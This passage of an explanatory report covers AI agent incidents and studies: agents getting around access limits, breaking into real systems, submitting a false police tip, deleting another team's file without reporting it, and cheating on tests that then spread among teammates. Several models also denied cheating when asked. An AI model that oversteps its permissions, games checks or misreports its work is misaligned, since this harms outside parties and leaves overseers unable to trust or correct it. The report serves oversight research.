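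The police did not know about this until Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The harm was therefore small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

### What a supervisor could have seen

Someone who read only the OpenAI agent's findings on medical spending might have noticed nothing wrong. A reader who asked for the source of every figure would have been more likely to notice a problem, because some of the data was not public. A person or an automatic check monitoring the agent's actions could have stopped it after its first attempt to get restricted data. But people cannot watch billions of runs, and a review weeks later can only limit the consequences.

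The false tip would have been easier to prevent. If the agent had needed approval to submit a form, the reviewer would have seen the name of a police website and could have refused without any technical knowledge. But reviewers facing a stream of random web pages would probably have started approving forms without reading them. Running such exercises on copies of websites is safer. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

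### Other cases and the companies' assessments

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a false tip through a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and said it was changing Claude's training. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip very well, because no restriction was blocking Claude, and it seems to have treated the real form as practice material.

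In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, according to Fortune.

Anthropic considers its October cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January, so Anthropic did not discover it until August.

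Anthropic notes that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never concealed what they did. It thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for these four incidents, but less reassuring about agents in general, because the agents that were researching medical spending and filling out web forms were doing ordinary tasks. Both of those agents, however, were running inside the companies that made them.

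### Cheating that spreads through a team

Hidden cheating is a different problem, because the agent may stay within its permissions and still deliver work that only looks finished. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

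Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. In the web shop, such a test might expect two $10 items to total $21. Agents were instructed not to write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore submitted correct code that failed one test, or reported the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the expected wrong answer.

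Agents in teams could also open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so the check rejected honest work and accepted cheating solutions.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model Vaid used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

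| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an example. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Four of 68 agents in teams with an empty file cheated even though they had not read that sentence.

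Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of those with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, versus 2% of the rest.

### Why rejecting a cheat helped little

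A cheat in the shared file can influence other agents by showing them how to cheat and, if it is labeled as accepted, by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Rejection removes that apparent permission, but agents can still see the code, which may be the only example that passes every test. This would explain why agents copied accepted cheats more often but most still copied one that the automatic check had marked as rejected. The rejected label may also have had little effect because honest code normally had it too.

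The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. A supervisor who counted only rejected submissions would have thought the review was working. Deleting rejected cheats from the file might work better, but Vaid has not tested this.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment without labels, a message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the cheat was already marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

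Starting again with a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### How far the experiments resemble real work

The 94% figure comes from problems that agents could pass only by cheating, because every problem had a faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary projects. About 80% of the 20,111 agents in the study were GPT-5.6 Luna, and that total counts some agents once per round.

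Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so neither company's models reliably avoid cheating.

The conditions that let cheating spread also exist in real projects, where agents read one another's code in a common repository and automatic tests often decide which code gets in. In the port of Bun, agents replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. In Vaid's experiments, someone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the cheats to the correct code, but could have seen the problem by reading the code. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

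### Cheating rates by model

How much a user needs to check an agent's work depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it, so the user would have seen only that there was space again.

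The table shows 8 of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
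| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Suppose a supervisor closely checks 10 jobs out of 100 and recognizes every cheat among them. If the agent cheats at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, the supervisor will almost certainly find a cheat and learn to check everything. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate, about four of the 100 jobs contain a cheat, but the supervisor has only a 34% chance of finding any. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, the chance is 8%. So a few clean spot checks can rule out a model that cheats very often, but they can't distinguish one that cheats occasionally from one that cheats rarely.

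Reviewers are also unlikely to recognize every cheat. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to detect cheating, and both can be unreliable. Asking the agent may not help either. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

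A model's rank can also change with the kind of test. GPT-6 Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated office work. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Astra took unauthorized actions more often than Sol in simulated cybersecurity tests. A company choosing a model would learn more from testing the candidates on its own work than from any single ranking.

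### Are these events too rare to matter?

Anthropic's records suggest that serious incidents are very rare on average, but the average is a poor guide to the risk of a particular job. After finding its fourth case, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. However, most of these transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which an agent could hardly have broken into anyone's systems. Among the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for closer review, the rate is one in 2.3 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that under much riskier conditions, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

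Users' reports suggest that most incidents do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how common such incidents are. Only 6% concern reward hacking, perhaps because users notice a deleted file more easily than cheating.

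Small cheats may still be a warning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such a model will cause more trouble when the stakes are higher. An incident in July 2026 shows how cheating on a test can lead to greater harm. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

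The argument that incidents are rare also leaves out who has to repair the damage. Suppose delegating saves a user 65 minutes per job, as with the export button, and one job in 100,000 causes a serious incident. By Lijo's calculation, delegating still saves time overall unless each incident takes more than 6.5 million minutes to repair, or about 52 years of full-time work, and almost no incident would take that long. But the user keeps the 65 minutes, while the repair may fall to people like the security staff at Services Australia, who gained nothing from the agent's work and had no chance to supervise it.
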